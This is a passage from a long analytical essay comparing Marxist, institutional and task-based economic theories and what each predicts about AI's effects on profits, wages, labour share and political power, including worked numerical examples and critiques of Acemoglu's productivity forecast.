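Marx believed that only human labour creates new value, and that a machine passes on to its products the value that went into making it. Profit comes from unpaid labour, and mechanisation undermines it by reducing the share of investment spent on wages. If wages are 20 of every 100 invested and workers do an hour of unpaid work for each paid hour, the profit is 20 percent. If wages are 10 and nothing else changes, it is 10 percent. Each firm gains by mechanising before its rivals, but the average return falls once they have all done it. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx added that a falling rate of profit speeds up centralisation, because smaller capitalists fail first.

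Marx listed forces that counteract the tendency of the rate of profit to fall, among them harder work, lower pay, cheaper machinery and foreign trade. Cheaper machinery turned out to be the important one. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, and real wages stay the same, the average rate of profit can't fall.

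The logic is easiest to see in an economy that produces only corn and uses it as seed, equipment and wages. The figures below are per worker per year.

| | Old method | New method, same wage | New method, same labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Seed and equipment used up | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Wage | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Profit | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Return on capital advanced | 33% | 43% | 25% |
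| Labour share of net output | 50% | 25% | 50% |

At the old wage, the new method raises the return from 33 to 43 percent, even though the ratio of constant to variable capital rises from 2 to 6. The return falls only if workers win a large raise, as in the last column. Firms would still keep the new method, since the old one would make no profit at a wage of 20.

In this economy, the rate of profit and the labour share both fall only if the new wage ends up between 15 and 20. The rate of profit rises if the wage is below 15, and the labour share rises if it is above 20. A Marxist who forecasts both declines is therefore also forecasting that the wage will end up in this range.

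Some Marxists reject the theorem. Andrew Kliman argues that it wrongly applies the same prices to what a firm buys and what it later sells. If technical progress makes goods cheaper in between, the owner earns less on the money spent. This is a reasonable worry for companies that fill data centres with hardware that may soon be worth much less. The argument supports a forecast of losses during rapid change, but hardly one of permanent decline.

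### Full automation and the AI investment boom

In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, reprinted by Jacobin as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Branko Milanovic asks what happens if AI takes over nearly all production. In Marx's theory, an economy with almost no workers has almost no profit, so there is little reason to invest. Milanovic doubts that AI will lower profits, but he uses a second sector to explain why Marx could still be right.

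Suppose the automated sector has capital of 900, with only 10 of it in wages. Another sector, of nurses, cooks and very good teachers, has capital of 100, with 80 in wages. If workers again do one unpaid hour for each paid hour, the sectors produce surplus value of 10 and 80. Investors move their money until both sectors earn the same rate of profit, which is 9 percent (90 on total capital of 1,000). The automated sector then receives 81, about eight times the surplus value its own workers produced. On its own surplus value alone, it would earn about 1 percent. Milanovic concludes that high profits from AI depend on growing demand for human work or on massive redistribution to people without jobs. He expects some workers to lose their skills and others, who will have to be better than the machines, to become much more skilled.

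His conclusion about full automation is the opposite of Trammell and Patel's, whose growth model has capital's share of income rising towards 100 percent. They disagree about whether machines can be a source of profit. In 1898 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev argued that an economy of machines making machines could have a positive rate of profit without any labour. In the corn economy above, if the new method needed no workers, 60 units of corn would still turn into 100, a return of 67 percent. Physical productivity is enough to produce that return, and Dmitriev seems to be right on this point.

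Milanovic's second reason for expecting zero profit is that people without wages can't buy the output. One reader replied with the Polish economist Michał Kalecki's result that profits equal investment plus capitalists' own consumption. Owners could then keep the economy going by selling to one another, which would be ugly but not obviously impossible.

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), the Marxist scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff considered whether a machine with fully general abilities might count as a worker and create value in Marx's sense. If so, capitalism could continue with very few people in it.

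In *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, a 2026 column on the website Pearls and Irritations, the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis describes a more hopeful version, held by the few Chinese economists who still take Marx seriously. They had worried about a "rent trap", in which falling industrial profits drive savings into property and other assets and weaken industry, but robots seem to offer a way out. If AI cuts the necessary labour in every industry to almost nothing, goods become so cheap that there is little value left to accumulate. They think American capitalism could not survive this without crises and wars, while a state that can tolerate low profits could automate fully and pass on the gains as cheap goods.

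Varoufakis asks whether the Chinese state would do so, or whether an elite would use AI to enrich itself, as he thinks Big Tech does. The argument also depends on every small manufacturer having access to Chinese AI for very little money, but some leading Chinese models are now closed.

Marxists speak of overaccumulation when capital has grown beyond what its owners can invest at a normal profit. Timcke argues that the AI boom is a response to overaccumulation in the United States, but can't cure it. Training a model takes enormous investment and relatively few workers. Competition between laboratories then pushes prices down towards the small cost of answering one more query, which leaves little to pay for the training. Timcke's example is OpenAI, which had a valuation of $300 billion against annual revenue of $12 billion in 2025, so its investors were paying for profits that did not yet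 exist.

He says his figures are consistent with a rising organic composition of capital but don't prove it, because the leading laboratories don't publish audited accounts. Some of his evidence is already out of date. His calculations put Anthropic's annual revenue at $5 billion, but his introduction gives $47 billion by mid-2026. He also cites the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 as a sign of a technical plateau, but models have improved greatly since then. Revenue growth doesn't establish that the laboratories are profitable, though, so his central claim remains open.

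Timcke expects "substantial capital destruction", whether through gradual mergers, a sudden crash or a slow change into a regulated utility, but he declines to say when. The journalist Paul Mason similarly expects a "spectacular liquidation" in Western finance before anyone builds a machine that can out-think people. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but a forecast that allows for so many endings and sets no date is easy to satisfy. A non-Marxist who thought the shares were overpriced would also have predicted a fall. Separate support for the Marxist explanation would require evidence that profitable outlets for investment elsewhere in the economy had dried up before the boom began.

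### Capitalism or technofeudalism?

Timcke thinks AI companies face too much competition to make money. Pasquinelli thinks they make their money from monopoly rent, which is income from controlling something others need. Varoufakis goes further and says the system is no longer capitalism. His *Technofeudalism* (2023) argues that platforms such as Amazon have replaced markets with private domains, where sellers pay the owner for access much as peasants paid a lord, and users improve the domain for free with their data. In 2020 the French economist Cédric Durand made a related argument that digital giants increasingly make money by capturing value that others produce, and that their customers can't realistically leave.

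Varoufakis (2026), in *Can we escape AI slavery?*, applies the idea to AI and agrees both with those who see a bubble and with those who expect AI to keep growing. Selling chatbot subscriptions is ordinary capitalist production, and he thinks this side of AI is a bubble about to burst, while the other side will keep growing.

Evgeny Morozov gave the best-known reply in *New Left Review* in 2022. He argued that feudal lords had little reason to invest in production, whereas the technology giants spend huge sums on research and infrastructure because they fear competition from one another, as Marx expected of capitalists. He added that capitalists have always combined ordinary profit with monopoly, state favours and seizure, so rents alone don't show that a new system has emerged. Leelatham, in *The Digital Veil*, also argues that Marx's law of value still applies to platforms.

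AI spending supports Morozov's view that the big platforms are still capitalist. Microsoft, Google and Meta each committed between $60 billion and $100 billion to AI infrastructure for 2024 to 2027, according to Timcke, and a feudal lord with captive peasants would have little need to invest so much. Varoufakis can answer that the companies are building their next set of domains. Calling the system capitalist or feudal changes few forecasts about income or ownership, but it does affect the remedy, since higher wages do little for a small seller whose main problem is the platform's fee.

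### Which predictions did Marx hedge?

Marx stated some of his predictions much more firmly than others, and he was firm about two of them in one chapter but cautious in another. Most of the statements below come from chapters 25 and 32 of the first volume of *Capital*.

| Prediction as machinery spreads | How firmly Marx made it |
|---|---|
| The wage part of capital shrinks | Firmly, though he noted that cheaper machines slow the fall and that total wages can still rise |
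| The reserve army grows with wealth | Hedged: many circumstances modify this law |
| Wages rise and fall as the reserve army shrinks and refills | Firmly for the whole economy, but not for a single industry |
| Workers fall behind owners (relative impoverishment) | Firmly over the long run, with exceptions in booms |
| Workers' living standards fall (absolute impoverishment) | Inconsistently: chapter 25 allows for higher pay, chapter 32 has only growing misery |
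| A few owners absorb the rest | Hedged in chapter 25, where new firms and inheritance split up capital; unhedged in chapter 32 |
| The average rate of profit falls | Hedged with a list of opposing forces |
| Employers use machines to break strikes and reduce skill | Firmly |
| Workers organise, revolt and take over the means of production | Firmly in *Capital*, but with no date |

The two kinds of impoverishment need to be kept separate, because much of the argument about Marx is between people refuting one and people defending the other. In 1863 William Gladstone, Britain's finance minister, told Parliament that the rich had been growing richer and the poor "less poor". Marx replied that if workers were only less poor while the wealth they produced for others had soared, they were relatively just as poor as before. This is a claim about shares, and it would hold in the earlier ten-year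 example, where pay bought a tenth more but labour's share fell by five points. Rising real wages refute only the other claim, which is about living standards.

In his best-known sentence on the subject, Marx writes that the worker's lot must grow worse, "be his payment high or low". He had in mind monotonous work, dependence and loss of control, which wage data can't measure. Surveys of autonomy and pace of work can measure them, but Marx never said how much deterioration he expected.

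### Has history refuted Marx?

Mises Wire's *Artificial Intelligence Hammers in the Final Nail in Karl Marx's Coffin*, from an institute that promotes free markets, makes a common argument against Marx. It argues that two centuries of automation have multiplied what each worker can produce and living standards have soared, without machines creating a permanent class of unemployed people. It adds that AI weakens Marx's theory further because he expected machines to displace manual workers first, whereas AI is starting with managers, analysts and consultants while plumbers keep their jobs.

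The first point is right about living standards. British wages lagged for decades in early industrialisation, but wages there and in other rich countries later rose far more than chapter 32 would lead a reader to expect. The point is weaker against the rest of the list, because the labour share, the concentration of ownership and the quality of work can all move against workers while their pay rises.

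The point about managers is weaker than it looks, because Marx's working class consists of people who must sell their labour to live, which includes most analysts and middle managers. He also expected employers to replace skilled workers with less skilled ones wherever they could. If AI sent office workers to compete for other jobs, they would add to the reserve army of labour, and plumbers might soon face more competition.

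The critic's argument about politics is stronger. Marx expected a revolution by a class that was "always increasing in numbers" and that large-scale industry had trained and organised. No advanced capitalist country has had one. Jacobin reports that Cohen saw even the Soviet collapse as confirming historical materialism, presumably because the Bolsheviks had tried to build socialism before the productive forces were ready. This defence fits the 1859 Preface, but it makes the theory hard to test against any failed revolution.

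AI raises a problem that Marx's defenders have not really solved. In his account, workers could win because employers needed them and factories brought them together. An employer who needs few people has less to fear from a strike, so automation on a large enough scale could weaken the workers' movement that Marx expected it to create.

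## What do institutional economists predict?

Marx expected large-scale industry to create the movement that would overturn the rules of property. Institutional economists start from the rules and ask who writes them, enforces them and is strong enough to change them. Most of their forecasts therefore depend on laws and organisations, since the same machine can raise wages under one set and lower them under another.

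### The older school

Thorstein Veblen separated industry, which makes goods, from business, which makes money. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he argued that absentee owners, who lived off companies they did not run, profited by keeping output below capacity, because scarcity kept prices high. He imagined the engineers, who knew how to run the plants at full capacity, taking over, although he thought this was a long way off. They never did, and AI engineers, who often receive part of their pay in company shares, seem even less likely to try.

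John R. Commons's *Legal Foundations of Capitalism* (1924) traces how American judges in the late nineteenth century widened the meaning of property from physical things to expected earnings. A state that cut a railway's rates could then be taking its property, even if it seized no track. This shifted the balance of power between railways and their customers without any change in technology. Courts face a similar question when they decide whether an AI developer must pay the people whose writing trained its model.

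John Kenneth Galbraith made the most hopeful forecast of the three. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that power on one side of a market tends to produce opposing power on the other. Giant steel and car companies led to giant unions, and large food manufacturers led to large grocery chains. He wanted the government to help where this response was slow. For AI, the theory implies that a few dominant laboratories would provoke strong unions, buyers or regulators. The American record on unions is discouraging, because membership fell from about a third of private-sector employees in the early 1950s to about 6 percent now, even though big companies remain.

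### North's route from Marx to institutions

Douglass North, who shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics, was a Marxist as a young man and then became a fairly orthodox economist. In *Introduction to the Douglass C. North Memorial Issue*, Hodgson (2016) describes how North's visit to a Dutch maritime museum in the 1960s helped change his mind. The model ships barely improved over time, but they carried fewer guns. In a 1968 paper, North argued that ocean shipping had become more productive largely because piracy declined, which allowed smaller crews and cheaper insurance, and because bigger markets let ships carry goods in both directions.

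In *Institutions*, North (1991) counts informal constraints such as customs and taboos as institutions, as well as constitutions and property law. At first he thought competition would eliminate inefficient rules, but many countries stayed poor for centuries under bad ones. Standard theory could trace their poverty to low saving and poor schooling, but North wrote in *Institutional Change* that it could not explain why people failed to save and study if the returns were so high.

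In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), North called Marx's framework the most powerful existing account of long-run change because it included institutions, property rights, the state and ideology, which neoclassical theory left out. He also credited Marx with seeing the tension between old property rights and the potential of new technology. According to Hodgson, North objected, much as Elster did, that Marxists overlook each worker's temptation to let others take the risks. North thought shared beliefs about justice could overcome this free riding, so he made ideology part of his theory.

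By 1990 North no longer expected competition to fix bad institutions. Institutions are path dependent, meaning that past rules limit which changes are feasible now, and people who have prospered under the old rules have reasons to keep them. Veblen had made a similar complaint in 1914 about the "triumph of imbecile institutions over life and culture". North's theory implies that a country that copies another's AI law will often get different results, because its informal norms are different. The theory is much less helpful for predicting timing, because North never really explained how new beliefs take hold.

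### Acemoglu's frontier

Acemoglu built on North's work and made it more formal. He describes a loop in which power shapes the rules and the rules shape the next generation's power. This loop can lock in an elite, but it can also spread power more widely. European settlers in North America and Australia could resist harsh rule or move away, and their rulers were less willing to use violence against them than against Indigenous people. The settlers won secure property, which helped them demand a political voice, and that voice helped protect their property.

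The best-known evidence for this theory comes from former colonies. Acemoglu argues that Europeans settled where they were less likely to die of disease and built more inclusive institutions there. Using settlers' death rates from centuries ago to isolate the effect of institutions, he estimates that they may account for about half of the income differences among former colonies today. David Albouy argued in 2012 that many of the death rates were borrowed from other countries, and Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2004 that settlers may have raised incomes through their education rather than the institutions they built. Even if Acemoglu is right, this evidence helps explain why some countries are rich but does little to predict how income will be split between wages and profits when a new machine arrives.

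For that, he uses a curve he calls the utility-technology possibilities frontier. It plots how well off the rich are against how well off the poor are, and joins the best combinations a society can reach with the technologies and policies available to it. Stronger unions or a simple cash transfer move the society along the curve. A monopoly that discourages work and investment shifts the whole curve inward, and better institutions or better technology can shift it outward.

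An elite can gain even when the curve shifts inward. In Acemoglu's model, owners can take a fraction of wages through monopoly, coercion or weak property rights, and workers respond by working less. The table applies his formulas to an economy where labour would get 60 percent of output if owners took nothing, and where effort is proportional to take-home pay per unit of effort.

| Fraction of wages taken | Output | Owners get | Workers keep |
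|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Half | 74 | 52 | 22 |
| Four-fifths | 50 | 44 | 6 |

Owners would rather have 52 out of 74 than 40 out of 100. If they take more than half, they lose too. Acemoglu thinks elites sometimes end up taking that much anyway, because nothing stops them from changing the terms after people have worked or invested, and people who expect this work and invest less.

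If a reform or a new technology stopped owners from taking wages, output would rise from 74 to 100. Workers would gain 38 and owners would lose 12. The workers' gain is more than enough to compensate the owners, but if no tax or payment can transfer the money, the owners will oppose the change. Acemoglu calls this the problem of economic losers.

### When does an elite block a technology?

Sometimes the elite could collect compensation now but fears losing the power to collect it later. Acemoglu calls this the problem of political losers. Suppose an elite gets uC a year if it blocks a new technology, and uA a year if it adopts the technology and stays in power. If it adopts, it has a probability p of soon losing power, after which it gets only uB a year. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the elite puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's, so a patient elite has a δ close to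 1.

Blocking pays uC every year, which is worth

uC ÷ (1 − δ)

Adopting pays uA this year, and then either uA or uB in every later year:

uA + δ × [(1 − p) × uA + p × uB] ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns the comparison into uC against uA − δ × p × (uA − uB). The elite therefore blocks the technology when

δ > (uA − uC) ÷ (p × (uA − uB))

The numerator is what the elite gains each year if all goes well, and the denominator is its expected yearly loss from the political risk.

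| Case | uA | uC | uB | p | Blocks if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure elite | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Secure elite | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.67 (never) |
| Insecure elite, rivals abroad adopt | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 (never) |
| Adoption with tighter control | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 2.00 (never) |

Since δ is always below 1, the elite never blocks when the threshold is 1 or more. With the payoffs in the top row, this happens whenever the chance of losing power is no more than one in three. Patience makes blocking more likely, because a patient elite cares more about the years it might spend out of power. This is surprising, since economists usually expect patient people to invest more.

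Acemoglu uses this to explain why the Russian and Habsburg empires resisted railways and factories in the nineteenth century. The Habsburg adviser Friedrich von Gentz asked how the government could rule over the masses if they became "well-off and independent".

The two lower rows matter more for AI. If blocking a technology lets rival countries get ahead, blocking becomes less attractive, and in the example a fall in uC from 8 to 7 is enough to rule it out. An elite can also adopt a technology in a form that earns it slightly less but keeps it safer, and Acemoglu mentions surveillance and repression as examples. A government that fears its citizens is therefore more likely to censor chatbots and use AI to watch people than to ban AI altogether. The model's weakness is that nobody can observe p or δ, so a historian can always choose values that explain an elite's decision after the fact.

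Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy in a similar way. When the poor are organised enough to threaten a revolution, the rich can promise to share more, but they could break that promise once the threat has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it gives the poor lasting power. The argument depends on the threat of revolution, which the rulers of a state run largely by machines would have less reason to fear.

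### Critical junctures

Acemoglu and Robinson use the term critical juncture for a disruption, such as the arrival of industrial machinery, that makes differences between institutions matter much more than usual. Before industrial machinery, a country with somewhat better laws was perhaps a little richer than a similar country. Afterwards, it could industrialise while the other fell far behind. Small differences can also push institutions in opposite directions. Costa Rica and Guatemala once belonged to the same colonial kingdom, but they had different farm sizes and Indigenous populations, and after independence Guatemala's institutions became much more repressive.

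At the end of the nineteenth century, companies such as Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel dominated their industries in the United States and were gaining political power. In medieval Venice, a few rich families in a similar position had shut newcomers out of politics and trade. American reformers instead passed antitrust laws and an income tax, and made some room for collective bargaining, which Acemoglu thinks helped later productivity gains reach workers.

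Acemoglu suggests that AI may be another critical juncture. This implies that countries will diverge, but it doesn't help much in predicting which will do well. He says researchers still have to work out when critical junctures improve institutions and when they lead to resistance or collapse.

### The forecast for AI

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people choose the direction of technology, and that powerful people have the most say. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu fits this argument into the frontier model. He argues that from about 1980, deregulation, better-organised business lobbies and weaker unions moved the United States along the frontier in favour of owners, managers and highly skilled workers. Ideas mattered too, and a study he wrote with Alex He and Daniel le Maire found that managers with a business education paid lower wages in the United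 States and Denmark. Companies then put more effort into automation, which tilted the frontier itself further towards the rich.

AI could continue this through excessive automation, which means using machines for work that people still do better. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in a unionised job and could produce $20 an hour elsewhere. A machine can do the job for $25. The company saves $5 an hour by automating, but the worker loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off. With excessive automation, the curve moves inward and most workers lose. If companies and governments instead direct AI towards making workers more productive, the curve moves outward and the gains are more equal.

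Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that AI's current path was "neither good for the economy nor for democracy", as quoted in MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023). They expected "so-so" automation, like supermarket self-checkouts, which adds little to productivity and shifts work to customers and money to shareholders. They also expected the winners to gain political influence and use it to stay ahead. Johnson said past automation had worked out better because it came with new tasks for people and "sufficient countervailing power", which is Galbraith's phrase. Their remedies included taxes that favour employment over automation, public money for a wider range of research, and a tax on digital advertising.

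The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, agrees that the direction of technology is a choice but rejects two assumptions behind their gloomy forecast. The first is that AI won't raise productivity much. Gans pointed out in 2023 that programmers using AI tools were already up to 50 percent more productive, and he expected companies to reorganise only where the gains were large. The second is that managers will be short-sighted about what workers contribute. Both Gans and the book cite radiologists, whom experts had expected AI to replace within a few years but who were instead in greater demand. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from this that people and machines work best together, while Gans concludes that employers can work this out without being steered.

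Gans was right about what AI can do. Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that AI could not perform essential tasks requiring flexibility and communication, but AI agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes so-so automation less likely to be a problem, but a machine that is much better than the worker it replaces can raise output and still give its owner a larger share of the gains. The forecast about power could therefore hold even if the one about productivity fails.

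### Will countries diverge?

Power-resources theory, which comes from sociology, makes more specific predictions about countries. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi developed it in books such as *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983). In this theory, owners get power from their capital, while workers have only their numbers, which give them power when they organise in unions and vote for parties that represent them. Where workers do this, as in Sweden, the theory predicts a bigger welfare state and less inequality. It therefore implies that a new technology should do less damage to wages where unions are strong.

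Peter Hall and David Soskice put more weight on employers in *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). In liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, companies hire and fire easily, raise money on stock markets and employ people with general skills. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan, companies rely on patient lenders, industry-wide bargaining and long apprenticeships. Each arrangement supports the others, so a country can't easily change just one. Hall and Soskice expected liberal economies to be better at radical innovation and coordinated ones at steady improvement. For AI, this suggests American companies would invent more of the models and cut staff faster, while German ones would retrain people to use AI in the products they already make. The prediction about American companies fits fairly well, although China, the other leading country in AI, belongs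 to neither type.

The theories disagree about why German employers cooperate with their workers. According to Hall and Soskice, they do it partly because they need skills that take years to learn. If AI makes these skills cheap, employers lose a reason to cooperate, and Germany should start to look more like the United States. According to Korpi's theory, cooperation depends on whether unions and their political allies stay strong. German collective agreements already cover a much smaller share of workers than in the 1990s, so some convergence began before AI.

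Acemoglu and Johnson also expect divergence. As Gans reports, they argue that companies in countries with stronger labour made different choices about technology and still competed in world markets. Gans finds this a compelling answer to managers who say they have no choice but to automate. *Power and Progress*, for example, praises Japanese carmakers for creating new tasks while they automated and for keeping their workers. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, replies that Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s, while American ones stagnated. But Japan's whole economy also grew slowly in those decades, so the wage figures don't settle whether its car companies chose well.

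National institutions may also have less influence on ownership than on jobs. A German union can bargain over how a factory uses an American AI model, but has little say over the model's price or who receives the profits.

### Can anyone steer technology?

Smith doubts that people can choose technology's direction in the way *Power and Progress* describes. He found no example in the book of a union or government pushing a company to develop a different technology to benefit workers. American unions in the 1960s demanded training for new machines that companies had already chosen. He also thinks the history is a "just-so story". When wages rise, the book credits technologies that created new tasks, such as the telegraph, and when wages stagnate, it blames automation. But the telegraph also replaced messengers, and digital technology also created jobs for web designers. The explanation can't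 be tested unless someone counts tasks before looking at wages.

His best example is textiles. *Power and Progress* blames early British machinery for replacing workers and holding down wages. Later versions of those machines were used in China and Bangladesh, where incomes rose rapidly. This counts against the idea that the machines alone held wages down in Britain. It is less of a problem for the broader claim that a technology's effects depend on the society that adopts it. But it gives little support to the claim about unions, because Bangladesh's garment workers had little bargaining power.

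Governments have steered some technologies. Subsidies for solar panels created a large market, and manufacturers learned to make them much more cheaply. Officials could know in advance that a solar panel would emit less carbon than a coal plant. But Noah Smith notes on his blog Noahpinion that Acemoglu and Johnson admit it is much harder to determine how a digital technology will affect wages and inequality. They suggest subsidising technologies that raise labour's share of income. Smith replies that a committee would have to guess the effects of things nobody has invented yet, and would delay companies while it did so.

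Smith prefers stronger industry-wide bargaining and wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. He argues that if companies have any idea which inventions will raise the demand for labour, a wage subsidy will encourage them to develop those inventions. Here he concedes more to Acemoglu and Johnson than he seems to think. If higher union wages push companies towards automation, as Marx also believed, then the price of labour does affect which machines get built. The remaining disagreement is over whether governments should use prices or pick technologies, and Smith has the better case.

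### Markets and their rules

The economist Dean Baker criticises the book in a review for CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. He thinks Acemoglu and Johnson write as if markets and technology naturally make the rich richer, and as if politics comes in only when workers try to get some of the money back. In his view, the rich have already used politics to write the rules. He says Bill Gates owes his fortune to copyright. The American government paid Moderna to develop a Covid vaccine and then let the company control its distribution, which created five billionaires. Trade policy exposed factory workers to competition from low-paid workers abroad but largely protected doctors, although a patient could consult a doctor in India by video.

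Acemoglu's lecture partly answers this, since his elite takes income through monopoly and fights to keep it. But Baker is useful for showing AI forecasters where to look. An owner's share depends on whether competitors may copy a model's behaviour, whether engineers may take what they know to a rival, and whether authors can charge for training data. Stronger copyright could help authors at the expense of AI companies, while stronger protection for models would help the companies. Decisions about these rules can shift a great deal of income even if AI's abilities don't change.

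### A theory that allows both outcomes

Acemoglu argues that AI may lead to either excessive automation or shared prosperity, depending on institutions. These are two conditional forecasts, and both can turn out to be wrong, just as a doctor can be wrong about how a patient will do with treatment and without it. But the forecasts become hard to test if we decide which institutional conditions were met only after we know the outcome.

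Some of what Acemoglu and Johnson write is open to that complaint. Noahpinion points to their definition of power as whatever determines which of two people gets a loaf of bread. On that definition, power explains every outcome. They also count persuasion as power, so they can explain inequality by the spread of pro-business ideas, although they say that luck has a lot to do with which ideas spread. Acemoglu says that norms and ideology are the part of his framework that needs the most work, and that this part lacks formal models and statistical evidence. If automation went too far in a country with strong unions, he could still blame the ideology of its engineers.

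Other parts are much easier to check. Union coverage, voting rights and competition law are visible before AI has its effect. If two countries adopt the same AI tools, and the one with stronger unions doesn't keep a higher labour share or create more new tasks for workers, that would count against the theory. The 2023 judgement that AI was already on the wrong path is even easier to prove wrong, because its only condition is that nobody changes course. It predicts small productivity gains, a falling labour share and growing political influence for AI's owners.

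## What do task-based models predict?

Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains came from a task-based model, in which people or machines do each of the tasks that make up production. These models are more precise than institutional theory about the steps between a new machine and a change in pay, so when a forecast fails, it is easier to find which number was wrong.

### From machines to new tasks

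The economist David Champernowne built the first task-based model in 1961, according to Nakamura and Zeira's *Automation and Unemployment* (2018). Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) used one to explain why some countries mechanise and others don't. In his model, machines save labour but need more capital, so they pay off only where wages are high. If a machine costs $12 for each hour of work it replaces, a factory that pays $20 an hour will buy it and one that pays $5 won't. Rich countries therefore mechanise first, which widens their lead.

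In Zeira's model, machines keep taking over tasks and no new tasks replace them, so labour's share of income falls towards zero, contrary to Kaldor's observation that the share stays roughly constant over time.

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which tasks machines take over first. Computers follow step-by-step instructions, so they replaced people in routine work such as filing and bookkeeping and helped people who solved unfamiliar problems. Modern AI learns from examples instead of written rules, so whether a task is routine is now a poor predictor of whether a machine can do it.

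*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) deals with the vanishing labour share by letting researchers create new tasks for people as well as automate old ones. Researchers in the model choose whichever is more profitable. When machines take over tasks, labour gets cheaper, so further automation saves less money and creating new tasks for people becomes more profitable. This can keep the labour share steady for a long time. But if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages, machines eventually do everything.

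Nakamura and Zeira get a more optimistic result from a similar model, in which unemployment caused by automation shrinks towards zero. Firms automate only while wages are high, and wages stay high only if new jobs appear faster than machines remove old ones, so each year a smaller fraction of workers loses a job to a machine. But they also assume that labour's share of income never falls to zero. They admit that this is an assumption about the future, and anyone who fears that AI will push the share to zero has no reason to accept it.

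### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo split the effect of technology on wages into three parts. The displacement effect is what labour loses when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the gain from cheaper production, which raises demand for all the work people still do. The reinstatement effect is what labour gains when new tasks for people appear.

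Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. People do 60 of them at first. Machines then take over 6 of these, and output per worker rises by 5 percent. Later, 4 new tasks for people replace 4 old automated ones.

| | Start | Machines take 6 tasks | People gain 4 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks people do | 60 | 54 | 58 |
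| Labour share | 60% | 54% | 58% |
| Output per worker | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Pay per worker | 60 | 56.7 | 60.9 |
| Pay compared with start | | −5.5% | +1.5% |

Displacement alone cuts pay by 10 percent, because labour's share of output falls from 60 to 54 percent, and the productivity effect offsets about half of that cut. Output per worker would have to rise by 11 percent to keep pay where it was. If it rose by 15 percent, pay would go up by 3.5 percent, even with labour's share at 54 percent. Automation that raises productivity a lot is therefore safer for wages than automation that raises it a little. The new tasks add nothing to output in this example, though in practice they probably would.

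The fall in pay also depends on capital being scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2018 that automation may reduce wages when the stock of capital is fixed. Their more recent work assumes that firms can buy as many machines as they like at a constant cost. Under that assumption, automation always raises the average wage if labour markets are competitive, though particular groups can still lose. The 5.5 percent cut is best read as a forecast for the years before firms have had time to invest in more capital.

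Other technologies make workers more productive at tasks they already do. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a better drill. Such technologies have a small and uncertain effect on the labour share, and can even lower pay. If drillers make twice as many holes an hour but customers want only a few more holes, firms need fewer drillers. So a company's claim that its AI "augments" workers doesn't mean that their wages will rise.

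### How Acemoglu got 0.66 percent

To apply the arithmetic to AI, a forecaster has to know how many tasks it affects, which is usually estimated with an exposure measure. Researchers take the tasks that O*NET, a US government database, lists for each occupation and ask people or an AI model to judge which ones AI could help with. In a 2023 study, Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, with suitable software around it, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Adding up the exposed tasks gives each occupation a score.

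The exposure score reflects what raters judged AI could do at the time, whether or not any firm would find it worth paying for. It also doesn't indicate whether exposure helps or harms workers. Barr notes that educated and well-paid workers are the most exposed to generative AI, which is bad for them if AI replaces people but good if it helps them.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, combined exposure with a result known as Hulten's theorem. For small changes, an economy's productivity rises by the share of its costs that a technology affects, multiplied by the average saving on them:

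tasks affected = 19.9% exposed × 23% worth automating within ten years = 4.6%

cost saving = 27% of labour cost × 53.5% labour share of cost = 14.4%

productivity gain over ten years = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The 19.9 percent comes from Eloundou's exposure scores. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that only about that share of the work the technology could do was cheap enough to automate. The 27 percent is the average from two experiments with early AI tools, one that saved customer-support staff 14 percent of their time and one that saved professionals 40 percent on short writing assignments. Acemoglu then cut the total to about 0.53 percent because some of the remaining tasks are harder to learn than those in the experiments. He expected GDP to rise by a total of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years once firms invest more in response, according to MIT's *What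 do we know about the economics of AI?*.

The first three inputs are out of date because AI has improved. Raters scored exposure in 2023, when language models mostly answered questions, whereas agents now carry out long software projects on their own. Computer vision often needed expensive fitting to each site, but the same language model can serve an insurer and a school. The two experiments measured labour savings when people used an assistant, not when they handed over the whole job. If 40 percent of tasks are exposed, half of those are worth automating, and the labour saving is 50 percent, the same multiplication gives 5.3 percent, eight times Acemoglu's figure. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that his low forecast comes mainly from the inputs rather than the theory.

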